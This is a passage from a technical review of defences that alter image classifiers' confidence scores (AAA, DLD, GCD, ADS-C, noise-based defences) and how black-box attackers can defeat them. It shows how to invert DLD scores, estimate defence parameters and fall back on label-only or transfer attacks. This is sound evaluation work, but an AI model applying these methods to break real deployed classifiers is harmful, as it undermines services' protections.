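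DLD looks harder to undo, because the attacker doesn't know which branch a score came from. But the branches occupy separate parts of each interval. The lower one runs from $b$ to $b + h\tau$ and the upper one from $b + h\tau$ to $b + \tau$, so the displayed value identifies the branch. Let $d$ be the displayed margin and $q = d - \lfloor d/\tau \rfloor\,\tau$ its height above the bottom of the interval. Then

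$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q - h\tau}{1-h} & \text{if } q \ge h\tau \\[2ex] \dfrac{h\tau - q}{h} & \text{if } q < h\tau, \end{cases}$$

and the true margin is $\lfloor d/\tau \rfloor\,\tau + r$.

Take $\tau = 6$, $h = 0.3$ and a true margin of 7.2. The bottom of the interval is 6, the branches meet at 7.8, and the defence can return either 8.64 or 7.44. If the attacker sees 8.64, it lies above 7.8, so it came from the upper branch:

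$$6 + \frac{2.64 - 1.8}{0.7} = 7.2$$

If the attacker sees 7.44, it came from the lower branch:

$$6 + \frac{1.8 - 1.44}{0.3} = 7.2$$

The attacker can recover 7.2 from either value after a single query, without needing to know the strips in $S$. The fine mixing that prevents reversal does not protect against this calculation.

Fu and colleagues say they chose a fixed rule over a random one because an attacker could repeat a query to a random defence until both values appeared, then use the larger one. They say this would take 5 queries on average if the branches were equally likely. The correct average is 3, the same as the number of coin tosses needed to see both heads and tails. But the attacker doesn't need both values, and the fixed version is just as easy to decode as the random one.

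DLD has a second leak, because it changes only the top logit. If "dog" and "truck" are both below the top class and the dog score doubles relative to the truck score, the true dog logit has risen by 0.69 against the truck logit. An attacker could use this to raise one wrong class relative to the others without knowing anything about the defence. Comparing wrong classes doesn't show what happens to the correct class, so it is a weaker guide than the true margin.

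AAA-sine is the hardest of these rules to undo because several true margins can produce the same displayed margin. With a period of 6 and $\alpha = 0.7$, a displayed margin of 3 could come from a true margin of 0.58, 3 or 5.42. The attacker would have to track which part of the curve the picture is on, for example by querying a few intermediate pictures. This makes AAA-sine weaker than DLD against reversal but stronger against decoding.

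### If the attacker doesn't know the parameters

Chen and colleagues consider adaptive attacks unrealistic because an attacker who sees only outputs has to discover the defence first. That takes extra queries, but discovering the formulas used by AAA-linear and DLD shouldn't take many.

An attacker can detect the defence at the decision boundary. Binary search, as in HopSkipJump, can find a picture almost exactly on the boundary, where the true margin is almost zero. An undefended classifier would show that margin. AAA-linear without its calibration term would instead show a margin of almost $\tau$, so the attacker could read off the period directly. The calibration term would make this reading less precise.

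DLD would display a margin of $h\tau$ at the boundary, or 1.8 with the published settings. The attacker can find $h$ and $\tau$ separately by querying a series of pictures along a short straight line, over which the true margin changes at a roughly constant rate. The displayed margins lie on two lines, one rising by 0.7 and the other falling by 0.3 for every unit of true margin. The ratio of the slopes gives $h = 0.3$, and dividing 1.8 by 0.3 gives the period, $\tau = 6$. A few dozen queries might be enough, and the attacker can reuse the result on every later picture.

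An attacker could also try the default values, since the code for both defences is public. A wrong guess would be easy to spot because the recovered margins would not approach zero where the label changes.

Rounding hinders the attacker more than secrecy does. When DLD displays a margin of 7.44, the runner-up's score is about 0.0006. If the service rounds scores to four decimal places, the displayed margin could be anywhere between about 7.34 and 7.51, and dividing by $h$ on the lower branch widens the range for the true margin to about 7.0 to 7.5. A defender could also secretly vary $\tau$ and $h$ from picture to picture, which would force the attacker to estimate them again each time, but neither published defence does this.

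### Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA and DLD compute the displayed margin from the true margin alone, so an attacker may be able to reverse the calculation. Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), which Javeri and colleagues published in October 2026, uses the network's internal gradients as well as the true margin.

Here the margin $f$ is the difference between the two highest probabilities $p$, and $\tilde f$ is the same difference in the altered probabilities $\tilde p$. GCD tries to make the gradient that the attacker would infer point as far as possible from the true one:

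$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \langle \nabla_x f,\ \nabla_x \tilde f\,\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|p - \tilde p\|_1 \le \xi$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing directions. The parameter $\xi$, set to 0.5, limits the total change to the probabilities.

The problem is circular, because the gradient of the altered margin depends on how the altered scores change from one picture to the next, and the defender hasn't computed those scores yet. Javeri and colleagues get around this by assuming that the altered logits respond to the pixels in the same way as the true ones. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of each pixel value on each logit. The ideal gradient with respect to the logits is then

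$$g^* = -J^{\mathsf T} J\, \nabla_z f,$$

and the defence searches for probabilities whose margin gradient lines up with $g^*$ as well as the limit allows. It rescales them to add up to one, and swaps scores where necessary to keep the original label on top. On ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores before rescaling, to save time.

This construction can turn the gradient by at most 90 degrees, measured over the logits. For any set of probabilities, raising the top logit increases the margin, and raising any other logit leaves it unchanged or reduces it, so the true and altered gradients have the same signs for every logit. This limit may explain why the angles Javeri and colleagues measured over the pixels on ten ImageNet pictures ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many near 50.

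The table gives attack success rates within 1,000 queries. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 0.05 on both datasets, and the $\ell_2$ budget for Square was 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: undefended, AAA-sine, GCD | ImageNet, ViT-B/16: AAA-sine, GCD |
|---|---|---|
| Square, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.38%, 43.41%, 30.71% | 26.74%, 33.83% |
| SignHunter, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.97%, 32.09%, 14.53% | 15.10%, 21.44% |
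| Bandits, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.03%, 38.08%, 28.12% | 22.28%, 21.94% |
| Square, $\ell_2$ | 87.76%, 9.77%, 4.15% | 10.90%, 12.38% |
| Bandits, $\ell_2$ | 82.68%, 3.33%, 0.94% | 8.17%, 3.35% |
| BruSLeAttack, $\ell_0$ | 79.78%, 66.78%, 38.59% | not tested |

GCD outperformed AAA-sine in every test on CIFAR-10 but did worse against Square and SignHunter on the vision transformer. The comparison somewhat favours GCD because Javeri and colleagues ran AAA-sine with a period of 4 and a swing of 0.5, while Chen and colleagues used 6 and 0.7 and found that larger values of both protect better.

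When Square succeeded against GCD on CIFAR-10, it needed only 11 queries on average. As with AAA, it succeeded mostly on pictures where one of the first patches changed the label, before the attacker had learned much from the scores. On most other pictures, the ordinary version of Square made no useful progress.

The distortion is larger than with the other defences. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the altered probabilities differed from the true ones by 0.58 on average in the $\ell_1$ norm, compared with 0.28 for AAA-sine. Moving 29 percentage points of confidence from the top class to other classes would produce a distance of 0.58. The average also exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, perhaps because the rescaling and label correction come after the constrained search.

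GCD needs access to the whole network, while AAA and DLD need only its logits. Javeri and colleagues report that GCD adds about 15% to computing time. That figure looks low, because computing the gradient of the margin requires a backward pass through the network, which usually takes at least as long as the forward pass that produced the scores. GCD then also has to solve an optimisation problem.

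### How well GCD's explanation and adaptive tests hold up

Javeri and colleagues attribute GCD's strength to the angle between the true and inferred gradients, but the measured angles don't explain the results very well. Over 100 Square steps on ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle averaged 25 to 28 degrees for GCD and 8 to 10 for AAA-sine. By their formula, a small random step would get the wrong sign about 15% of the time under GCD and 5% under AAA-sine. A 5% error rate could hardly explain the fall in Square's success from 99.38% to 43.41%. Even at 50 degrees, an attacker who follows the inferred gradient descends the true slope at 64% of the maximum rate.

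Their theorem on gradient-estimation attacks also doesn't prove that GCD makes the attacker take longer. It gives an upper limit on how far the attacker remains from finishing after a given number of steps. GCD raises that limit, but the actual distance can stay the same. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the theory behind an earlier defence.

To test adaptive attacks on the ViT-B/16, Javeri and colleagues combined Square with two existing methods. The first, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), sends each picture ten times and averages the answers to cancel out randomness. The second, Pendulum, changes direction after ten failures.

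| Defence | Ordinary Square | EOT | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 26.74% | 21.94% | 40.53% |
| GCD | 33.83% | 24.04% | 30.12% |

Both adaptive attacks did worse against GCD than ordinary Square, so their results are weak evidence of how GCD would fare against a real adaptive attacker. EOT was bound to do worse because GCD returns the same scores each time it receives the same image. Nine of every ten queries were therefore wasted, and the attacker could try only 100 different images within the 1,000-query limit. Pendulum suits a curve with alternating slopes, which GCD doesn't produce, and its successes against AAA-sine in *Random Logit Scaling* took well over 2,000 queries on average. Javeri and colleagues report 30.12% as GCD's worst case, but their own ordinary attack reached 33.83%.

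A black-box attacker who knows the method and $\xi$ still can't undo GCD with a simple formula, because the altered scores depend on the Jacobian at each image, which the attacker doesn't have. But the attacker could run GCD on a surrogate, where both the true and the altered scores are available, and train a model to predict the true scores from the altered ones. Whether that model would work on the target depends on how similar the surrogate's Jacobians are to the target's, much as a transfer attack depends on how similar their gradients are.

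## Why altered scores leave label and transfer attacks in place

AAA, DLD and GCD all change the confidence scores the target returns but keep its top label, so they don't hinder an attacker who never reads the scores.

### The argument

Let $c(x)$ be the label that the undefended classifier gives to a picture $x$. A score-altering defence returns different scores, but the highest one still belongs to $c(x)$, whatever picture anyone submits. For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, the adversarial examples are the members of the set

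$$A = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ c(x') \neq y\}.$$

This definition does not involve the scores, so the defended classifier has the same adversarial examples as the undefended one, at the same distances from the original picture.

A transfer attacker submits a fixed batch of pictures made using another model, and each picture succeeds if the target mislabels it. Altering the scores doesn't change the labels, so if 60 out of 100 pictures fooled the undefended target, the same 60 fool the defended one.

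A decision-based attacker chooses each query using the labels received so far. If $r$ stands for all the attacker's random choices, the next query is some function

$$q_{t+1} = F\big(x, y, r, c(q_1), \dots, c(q_t)\big).$$

If a label attack makes the same random choices with and without the defence, its first query is the same in both cases, because it depends on no answers. That query gets the same label, so the second query is also the same, and so on until the attack ends with the same picture. This holds for any query budget, even if the defence draws new random scores at every query, as long as it does not change the label.

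To learn how well HopSkipJump works against a network defended by DLD, a tester can therefore run it on the network without DLD.

The argument holds exactly for DLD and for *Random Logit Scaling*, which multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number. It holds almost exactly for AAA. Javeri and colleagues found that AAA-sine lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points on an ImageNet ResNet-50, a net loss of one and three images out of 1,000, respectively. AAA's search targets a certain margin and confidence but doesn't specify which class must score highest. This may explain the few changed labels.

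### Returning only the label is the limit

An attacker can always ignore the scores, so with the same budgets, the best attack on the defended network succeeds at least as often as the best label-only attack on the undefended one. No alteration of the scores can protect the network better than returning only labels, which would hold attacks to exactly this rate.

If a test shows a lower success rate than this limit, the tester used the wrong attack. In tests by Javeri and colleagues, AAA-sine cut Square's success against a ResNet-50 from 99.47% to 47.06%, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and 1,000 queries. With the same budget and number of queries, the label-only DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% of pictures against an undefended ResNet-50. The two tests used different pictures and perhaps different weights, but AAA-sine would barely affect DPAttack. An attacker who ignores the scores should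 therefore succeed about twice as often as one who relies on them.

These defences alter scores instead of withholding them because honest users may need them. Chen and colleagues argue that a classifier in real use must show when it is likely to be wrong. This argument is stronger for AAA-linear, which made confidence scores more accurate on CIFAR-10, than for DLD. DLD can report 51% confidence when the true figure is 99.7%, so some users would be better off with no score at all.

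### Rounding and shortened score lists

A service can also round its scores or list only the top few classes, which reveals less than full scores but more than bare labels.

If only two classes have any real probability, the top score rounds to 1 once the other score is less than half a unit in the last decimal place. This happens at margins above 2.9 with one decimal place, 5.3 with two and 9.9 with four.

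Many pictures start with margins above these values. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) measured median margins of 14.4 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, 8.3 for one trained on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and 5.5 for one trained on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). For half of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the margin would have to fall by at least 4.5 before an attacker who saw scores to four decimal places noticed any change.

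Nearer the decision boundary, the scores become informative again. When scores are rounded to one decimal place, the displayed score drops from 1.0 to 0.9 at a margin of 2.9, to 0.8 at 1.7 and to 0.7 at 1.1. An attacker could treat each drop as an extra boundary and find it by binary search, as in a label-only attack. Rounding therefore slows the attacker most at the start, on pictures the classifier is very sure about.

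Listing only the top few classes does even less against untargeted attacks. The attacker needs only the margin between the two leading classes, which can still be computed from the top five scores. If the service shows only the top class and its score, the attacker can still try to lower that score. The restriction hinders targeted attacks more, because the chosen class may not appear in the list. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from an image of the chosen class, but they needed about four times as many queries.

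Rounding and truncation destroy information, while AAA-linear and DLD mostly disguise it in ways an attacker can undo. Rounding to two decimal places looks much less effective in a test against an attacker who doesn't adapt, but no formula can restore the missing digits.

### Where the argument stops applying

The argument fails if the defence sometimes changes the label. Suppose a defender adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of two logits. The noise in the margin then has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A picture with a true margin of 3.1 gets the wrong label about 1.4% of the time, and one with a margin of 0.5 gets it about 36% of the time. A binary search near the boundary will therefore receive many wrong labels.

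Honest users also receive some of these wrong labels. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that noise of this size on the logits lowered accuracy by 0.44 points for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and by 2.2 points for an ImageNet ResNet-50. A transferred example that lies well inside the wrong region would still succeed nearly every time.

The argument also applies only to transferred examples made without the target's scores. Some attackers train their surrogate on those scores, or use them to choose the most promising of several candidates. False scores can then lead to a worse surrogate or a worse choice. The attacker can avoid this by training the surrogate on labels, as Papernot and colleagues did in 2016, but it may then match the target less closely.

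### Copying a model from altered scores

Research on model extraction provides the best measurements of this effect. Ullah and Khojasteh designed ADS-C to make a model's scores less useful for training a copy, without changing any of its labels.

The defender first trains a small network, the proxy, to stand in for the copy. For each query, the defender uses the proxy to estimate how much worse the copy would become if it learned to give each class slightly more probability. The defender multiplies these estimates by a strength $\lambda$ and adds them to the logarithms of the true probabilities, so the classes that would harm the copy most gain the most.

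With the same strength for every picture, this changes many labels. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it changed 26.1% of them on CIFAR-100 and 14.8% on CIFAR-10. ADS-C therefore sets a separate limit for each picture:

$$\lambda(x) = \min\left(\lambda,\ \min_{j:\,c_j > 0} \frac{\text{gap}_j - m}{c_j}\right),$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $\text{gap}_j$ is the top logit minus the logit of class $j$, $c_j$ is how fast the gap shrinks as the strength increases, and $m = 0.05$ is a small reserve that keeps the top class on top.

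If the cat picture has logits of 6, 4 and 1, and the defence shrinks the gap to "dog" at a rate of 10 and the gap to "truck" at a rate of 20, the strength at which each gap falls to 0.05 is $(2 - 0.05)/10 = 0.195$ for dog and $(5 - 0.05)/20 = 0.2475$ for truck. The defender can therefore use a strength of up to 0.195. At that strength, the scores for cat, dog and truck change from 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006 to about 0.438, 0.416 and 0.146. The label is still "cat", but a copy trained on these scores would learn to score "dog" almost as high as "cat" for this picture.

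Copies trained on these scores lost 29.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 17.4 on CIFAR-100 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. They were also less accurate than copies trained on the labels alone, by 29.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.1 on CIFAR-100. Subtracting these figures shows that training on the labels alone recovered practically all the lost accuracy, leaving a loss of about 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and none on CIFAR-10.

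This is less surprising given how confident the classifiers were. On CIFAR-10 the median top score was above 0.99999, so the true scores contained little information beyond the label.

Ullah and Khojasteh say that ADS-C reverses the incentive to train on scores, because a copier does better without them. A copier who knows this will use the labels, and one who doesn't could find out by training one copy on scores and another on labels, then checking which agrees more often with the target's labels on new pictures.

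*QUEEN* (2024), which introduces another defence against copying, reports a case where the scores help the attacker more. The table gives the accuracy of the copies. ModelGuard is an earlier defence that alters scores, and D-DAE+ is an attack that tries to recover the true scores before training a copy.

| Copy trained on | No defence | Rounding | ModelGuard | QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned scores | 80.79% | 79.91% | 54.02% | 0.5% |
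| Scores recovered with D-DAE+ | 80.79% | 79.61% | 74.26% | 68.34% |
| Labels only | 73.11% | 73.11% | 73.11% | 69.88% |

QUEEN appears to succeed completely against an attacker who trusts the scores, whose copies are right 0.5% of the time. But an attacker who reads only the labels gets a copy that is right 69.88% of the time, 3.23 points lower than without a defence. Rounding has almost no effect here. Recovering the scores works slightly better than ignoring them against ModelGuard.

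The bottom row also confirms the argument about labels. Copies trained on labels were exactly as accurate under rounding, ModelGuard and three other score-altering defences as with no defence. The same was true in three further settings, although accuracy ranged from 28.91% to 72.98%. The only defences that lowered the copies' accuracy were QUEEN and Adaptive Misinformation, which gives misleading answers to pictures unlike the training data.

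*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* stated in 2022 that defences that leave the top label unchanged "fail in a scenario where an attacker has access to only hard labels".

These experiments measured the copies' accuracy but did not use the copies to attack the target. A mediocre copy can still be a good surrogate, as in Papernot and colleagues' attack on MetaMind, so a 17-point fall in accuracy need not mean a similar fall in transfer success.

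### What the designers concede

The designers of these defences know about the gap. Fu and colleagues write that against label-only attacks DLD "neither helps nor harms defense". *Random Logit Scaling* calls its method "not effective against decision-based attacks". Chen and colleagues say that AAA does not apply to decision-based or transfer attacks because it has "only a negligible impact on the decision boundary". Javeri and colleagues focus on score-based attacks, which they consider stronger and harder to stop, and their main experiments test GCD only against these.

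Proponents of score-altering defences usually reply that the remaining attacks are impractical. Chen and colleagues say that a decision-based attack takes thousands of queries, compared with dozens for a score-based one, and that transfer attacks need training data that attackers can't realistically get. They add that attackers have no reason to fall back on labels when real services return scores. This last point doesn't help a score-altering defence, because false scores would give attackers a reason to use labels instead.

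To support the claim about queries, they tested RamBo, a label-only attack, on an undefended CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28. The table gives the network's accuracy after 2,500 queries per image, along with their results for Square.

| $\ell_2$ budget | RamBo, no defence | Square, no defence | Square, AAA-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.78% | 18.75% | 92.63% |
| 1.0 | 94.74% | 2.22% | 90.01% |
| 1.5 | 94.10% | 0.31% | 82.38% |
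| 2.0 | 69.50% | 0.02% | 72.99% |
| 2.5 | 10.38% | 0.01% | 63.46% |

They correctly point out that RamBo has hardly any effect even with a budget of 1.5, but the last two rows count against AAA. Since AAA changes almost no labels, RamBo would leave the defended network with about the same accuracy as the undefended one. With a budget of 2.0, that accuracy is already lower than the accuracy AAA keeps under Square. With a budget of 2.5, the defended network would keep about 10% accuracy rather than 63%.

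A budget of 2.5 is not extreme, because changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05, the limit in many $\ell_\infty$ tests, gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.77.

Label-only attacks have also come to need far fewer queries since then. For untargeted attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, DPAttack needs about as few queries as Square does on an undefended network, so the argument that label-only attacks need too many queries no longer holds in that setting. The argument is still reasonable for targeted attacks and for very small perturbation budgets, where even the best label-only attacks often don't succeed within 5,000 queries.

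The reply about training data is harder to judge. Anyone can download an ImageNet model to use as a surrogate, and the strongest transfer attacks work well even between architectures, but in most tests the surrogate and the target were trained on the same public dataset. A company that trains on private images with its own classes is probably safer, though few researchers have tested such a case. Attackers could still build a surrogate from its model's answers.

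### QueryNet

Chen, Huang and colleagues had built an attack of that kind before they developed AAA. *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (2021) describes QueryNet, which starts with three untrained surrogates and trains them only on the target's returned scores.

In each round, the attacker makes several candidate pictures using the surrogates' gradients and others using Square and a variant of it. The attacker submits only the candidate that the surrogates predict will have the lowest margin on the target, and keeps it if the target's margin falls. Either way, the attacker adds the target's answer to the training data and adjusts both the architectures and the parameters of the surrogates.

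On an undefended CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, this reduced the average number of queries per success from 366 with Square to 210. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, the average fell from 70 to 9.5. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where the average against Inception-v3 fell from 132 to 123, or to 75 if the attacker started with pretrained surrogates.

These averages depend on attacking many pictures at once. Making two queries for each of 10,000 pictures gives 20,000 examples for training the surrogates. An attacker who wants to change the label of a single picture would have far less training data.

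Chen and colleagues later used QueryNet to test AAA-linear on the same architecture, with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | No defence: 100 and 2,500 queries | AAA-linear: 100 and 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 39.38%, 0.09% | 81.36%, 80.59% |
| QueryNet | 13.50%, 0.03% | 50.01%, 49.63% |

QueryNet lowers the defended network's accuracy by 31 points more than Square does, and nearly all of the drop it causes comes within 100 queries. This is probably because changes made with a surrogate's gradient are often large enough to cross the decision boundary in one step, so the attacker doesn't need to follow the false margins to reach it.

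With AAA, accuracy under QueryNet stays at 49.63% because QueryNet trains its surrogates on the false scores and uses the false margins to decide which candidate pictures to keep. Chen and colleagues say that QueryNet cannot run on labels alone because choosing candidates this way requires scores. But an attacker could train the surrogates on labels and keep submitting new candidates until one changed the label. AAA would have almost no effect on that attack, so 49.63% is not a safe estimate of the accuracy that would remain.

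### Two earlier cases

Gradient masking caused a similar problem for defences against white-box attacks. Defensive distillation, for example, stopped FGSM examples computed on the target but not those computed on a surrogate. A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, so a white-box attack that succeeds less often than a transfer attack must be making poor use of the attacker's access to the model. Likewise, if Square succeeds less often than a label-only attack under the same limits, the network's scores are misdirecting its search, and the adversarial examples still exist.

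Fu and colleagues recount that adaptive attacks soon broke many defences that relied on hidden gradients. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related danger with AAA. It would raise a network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of robustness tests, "in an undesirable manner", because the network would be no more robust in the worst case.

The other case is membership inference, a privacy attack that tries to find out whether a particular picture was in the training data. The attacker usually checks whether the classifier is unusually confident about the picture. MemGuard, a 2019 defence, adds noise to the scores to mislead the attacker without changing the predicted label.

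Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, got around MemGuard by measuring how much they had to change a picture before its label changed. Training pictures tend to lie further from the decision boundary, so this distance can replace the confidence score. They used HopSkipJump, among other tools, to measure it. Their label-only attacks did about as well as earlier attacks that used the true scores. The defences that held up changed the training itself, through differential privacy or strong regularisation.

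## Defences that add randomness

Unlike AAA, DLD and GCD, a randomised defence can return different scores each time someone submits the same picture. The defender can add the randomness to the input, inside the network, to the output scores or to the scale of the logits. Of these, only random scaling always keeps the label, so it gives no protection against decision-based attacks.

### Four places for the noise

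Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add noise to the picture before the network sees it. If $F$ stands for the classifier's output scores, the user receives

$$F(x + \nu v), \qquad v \sim \mathcal N(0, I),$$

where $\nu$ is usually 0.01 or 0.02, or about 3 to 5 of the 255 brightness steps. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed the same method. Qin and colleagues also fine-tune some networks on noisy pictures, which lets them raise $\nu$ to 0.05.

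Randomized Feature Defense (RFD) adds noise inside the network. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, split the network into an early part $h$ and a late part $g$, and return

$$g\big(h(x) + \delta\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

In their experiments, the noise enters at the penultimate layer, just before the logits.

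Boundary Defense adds noise to the output, but only when the classifier is unsure. Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, call the outputs "softmax logits", but they are confidence scores between 0 and 1. The rule is

$$F'(x) = \begin{cases} F(x) & \text{if } \max_i F_i(x) > \theta \\ F(x) + V, \quad V \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

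The defence then clips the scores to the range from 0 to 1. Typical settings are $\sigma = 0.1$ and a threshold $\theta$ of 0.3 on ImageNet or 0.7 on CIFAR-10.

Random Logit Scaling (RLS), from July 2026, multiplies all the logits by one random number:

$$z' = m z, \qquad m \sim \mathcal U(a, b), \quad a > 0.$$

The lower limit $a$ is 0.5 and the upper limit $b$ is 10, 100 or 1,000. A positive multiplier never changes the label, but the other three defences can change it.

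### How noise hides a small improvement

In the earlier example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each logit gives the margin a standard deviation of 1.4, so the difference between two displayed margins has a standard deviation of 2. If the attacker lowers the true margin from 3.1 to 2.8, the displayed margin still rises 44% of the time. At the original margin of 3.1, the label is wrong on only about 1.4% of queries. The noise hinders the attacker more because the attacker has to detect a change of 0.3, while an honest user only needs the displayed margin to stay above zero.

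For a small random step, and a margin that is roughly linear, the chance of seeing the wrong sign is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\, s}{a}\right),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the displayed margin and $a$ is the typical change in margin that the attacker's step causes. A theorem in Nguyen and colleagues contains the same arctangent in another form. With input noise, $s/a$ is simply $\nu/\mu$, the defender's noise divided by the size of the attacker's test step. If $\nu = 0.02$ and $\mu = 0.001$, the sign is wrong 49% of the time. With $\mu = 0.01$, it is wrong 39% of the time.

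An attacker can therefore weaken the defence by taking larger test steps. *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) measures how much this helps. With $\nu = 0.02$ on a CIFAR-10 VGG-16, NES succeeded on 51.6% of images with test steps of 0.001 and on 94% with steps of 0.01. On an ImageNet Inception-v3, its success rate rose from 23.8% to 68.7%. Larger steps help only up to a point, because they also make the gradient estimate worse. Without any defence, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

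Qin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance of a wrong sign in random search, but it is too loose to show that the defence works. On CIFAR-10 with $\nu = 0.02$, the bound is above 1 for any step shorter than 2.2 in the $\ell_2$ norm, and moving every pixel value by 0.05 gives a step of length only 2.77.

Noise also distorts the stored margin that a random-search attacker tries to beat. After 100 queries on images with similar true margins, the stored value is the most favourable of 100 noisy readings. The next image beats it only about 1% of the time, even if its true margin is slightly better.

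RLS distorts large margins more than small ones. With $m$ between 0.5 and 10, a margin of 2.8 looks larger than one of 3.1 about 45% of the time. With the widest range, 0.5 to 1,000, and a true margin of 3.1, the top score rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic on more than 99% of queries. The service then returns little more than a label, because an attacker who subtracts probabilities sees no difference and an honest user sees 100% confidence almost every time.

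Nguyen and colleagues add noise to features late in the network because noise there can disturb the margin more for the same loss of ordinary accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 VGG-19, they tuned input and feature noise to give the same ordinary accuracy, 94.9%. After 1,000 queries by the Square attack, the network kept 30.6% accuracy with input noise and 61.0% with feature noise. The advantage was smaller on a ResNet-50, which kept 50.5% with input noise and 54.9% with feature noise.

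### Wrong labels near the boundary

Decision-based attackers make most of their queries near the decision boundary, where a little noise can flip the label. HopSkipJump is badly affected because its test steps are tiny, about 0.00007 in the earlier ImageNet example. Input noise with $\nu = 0.02$ typically moves the picture about 300 times as far along the gradient, so the returned label contains almost no information about the test direction.

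Qin and colleagues tested input noise as a defence against four label-only attacks, using a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 and an Inception-v3 on ImageNet. Sign Flip is an $\ell_\infty$ attack that shrinks the perturbation and flips the signs of randomly chosen entries. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: no noise, ν = 0.01, ν = 0.02 | ImageNet: no noise, ν = 0.01, ν = 0.02 |
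|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 97.2%, 7.1%, 6.5% | 82.6%, 8.8%, 2.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.8%, 40.7%, 37.7% | 85.0%, 20.9%, 12.1% |
| Sign Flip | 100%, 64.0%, 46.0% | 89.5%, 24.4%, 13.6% |
| RayS | 100%, 94.0%, 79.0% | 93.3%, 71.6%, 67.4% |

RayS holds up far better than the others, probably because it flips large blocks of pixels by the full amount. The points it tests are often far from the boundary, where the noise rarely changes the label. DPAttack uses similar flips and may hold up too, but these experiments don't include it.

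Nguyen and colleagues compared input and feature noise with AAA on CIFAR-10. The table gives ordinary accuracy, then accuracy under RayS and Sign Flip.

| Defence | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.66%, 0.1%, 20.5% | 96.28%, 0.0%, 6.4% |
| AAA | 97.70%, 0.1%, 20.4% | 96.30%, 0.1%, 5.7% |
| Input noise | 93.52%, 12.0%, 85.5% | 93.42%, 8.1%, 86.0% |
| Feature noise | 92.10%, 14.4%, 82.5% | 93.48%, 15.4%, 76.5% |

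The AAA row matches the undefended one almost exactly, as expected for a defence that doesn't change the predicted labels. Noise stops most Sign Flip attacks but lowers ordinary accuracy by about 3 to 6 points, and RayS still fools the network on most pictures. The VGG-19 with feature noise kept 62.8% accuracy after 10,000 Square queries, at about the same ordinary accuracy, but only 15.4% under RayS. A test that used only score-based attacks would therefore have overstated this defence's accuracy under attack by a factor of about four.

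Testers of a random classifier also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues count a picture as adversarial only if the average output gives the wrong label. But some attackers need just one error, and label noise helps them. In the example above, a picture with a true margin of 0.5 gets the wrong label 36% of the time, so an attacker who submits it three times has a 74% chance of getting at least one wrong label.

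### The gap in Boundary Defense

Aithal and Li report the best results against label-only attacks. In targeted tests on 100 ImageNet images, setting $\theta = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ reduced the success rates of Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack from 100% to zero. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network.

Targeted attacks are an easy case for this defence. It adds noise to all 1,000 ImageNet scores, and the largest addition among the 999 other classes averages about 0.32. A picture whose top score is 0.3 therefore keeps its label less than half the time and otherwise gets an almost arbitrary one, so an attacker who needs one particular class rarely sees it. Repeating the query and taking the most common label should help the attacker, since the true top class comes up far more often than any other single class. Aithal and Li's adaptive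 tests varied the query limit and the step size, but not the number of repeats.

The threshold can also leave the boundary between two classes unprotected. If no other class is in contention, both have a score of about 0.5 there. With $\theta = 0.3$, the defence then adds no noise, and the attacker gets correct labels and scores all the way across the boundary.

The untargeted results fit this explanation. On ImageNet with $\theta = 0.3$, SimBA still succeeded on 96% of pictures and Square on 38%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Square succeeded on 89% with $\theta = 0.5$ and on 10% with $\theta = 0.7$. A threshold above 0.5 closes the gap, but Aithal and Li found that it lowered ordinary accuracy by nearly 5 points on some ImageNet networks.

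### Examples well past the boundary

Qin and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Aithal and Li do not study transfer attacks. Qin and colleagues argue that attackers can rarely get the target's training data. RLS has no effect on transferred examples, but the effect of the other three defences has to be estimated.

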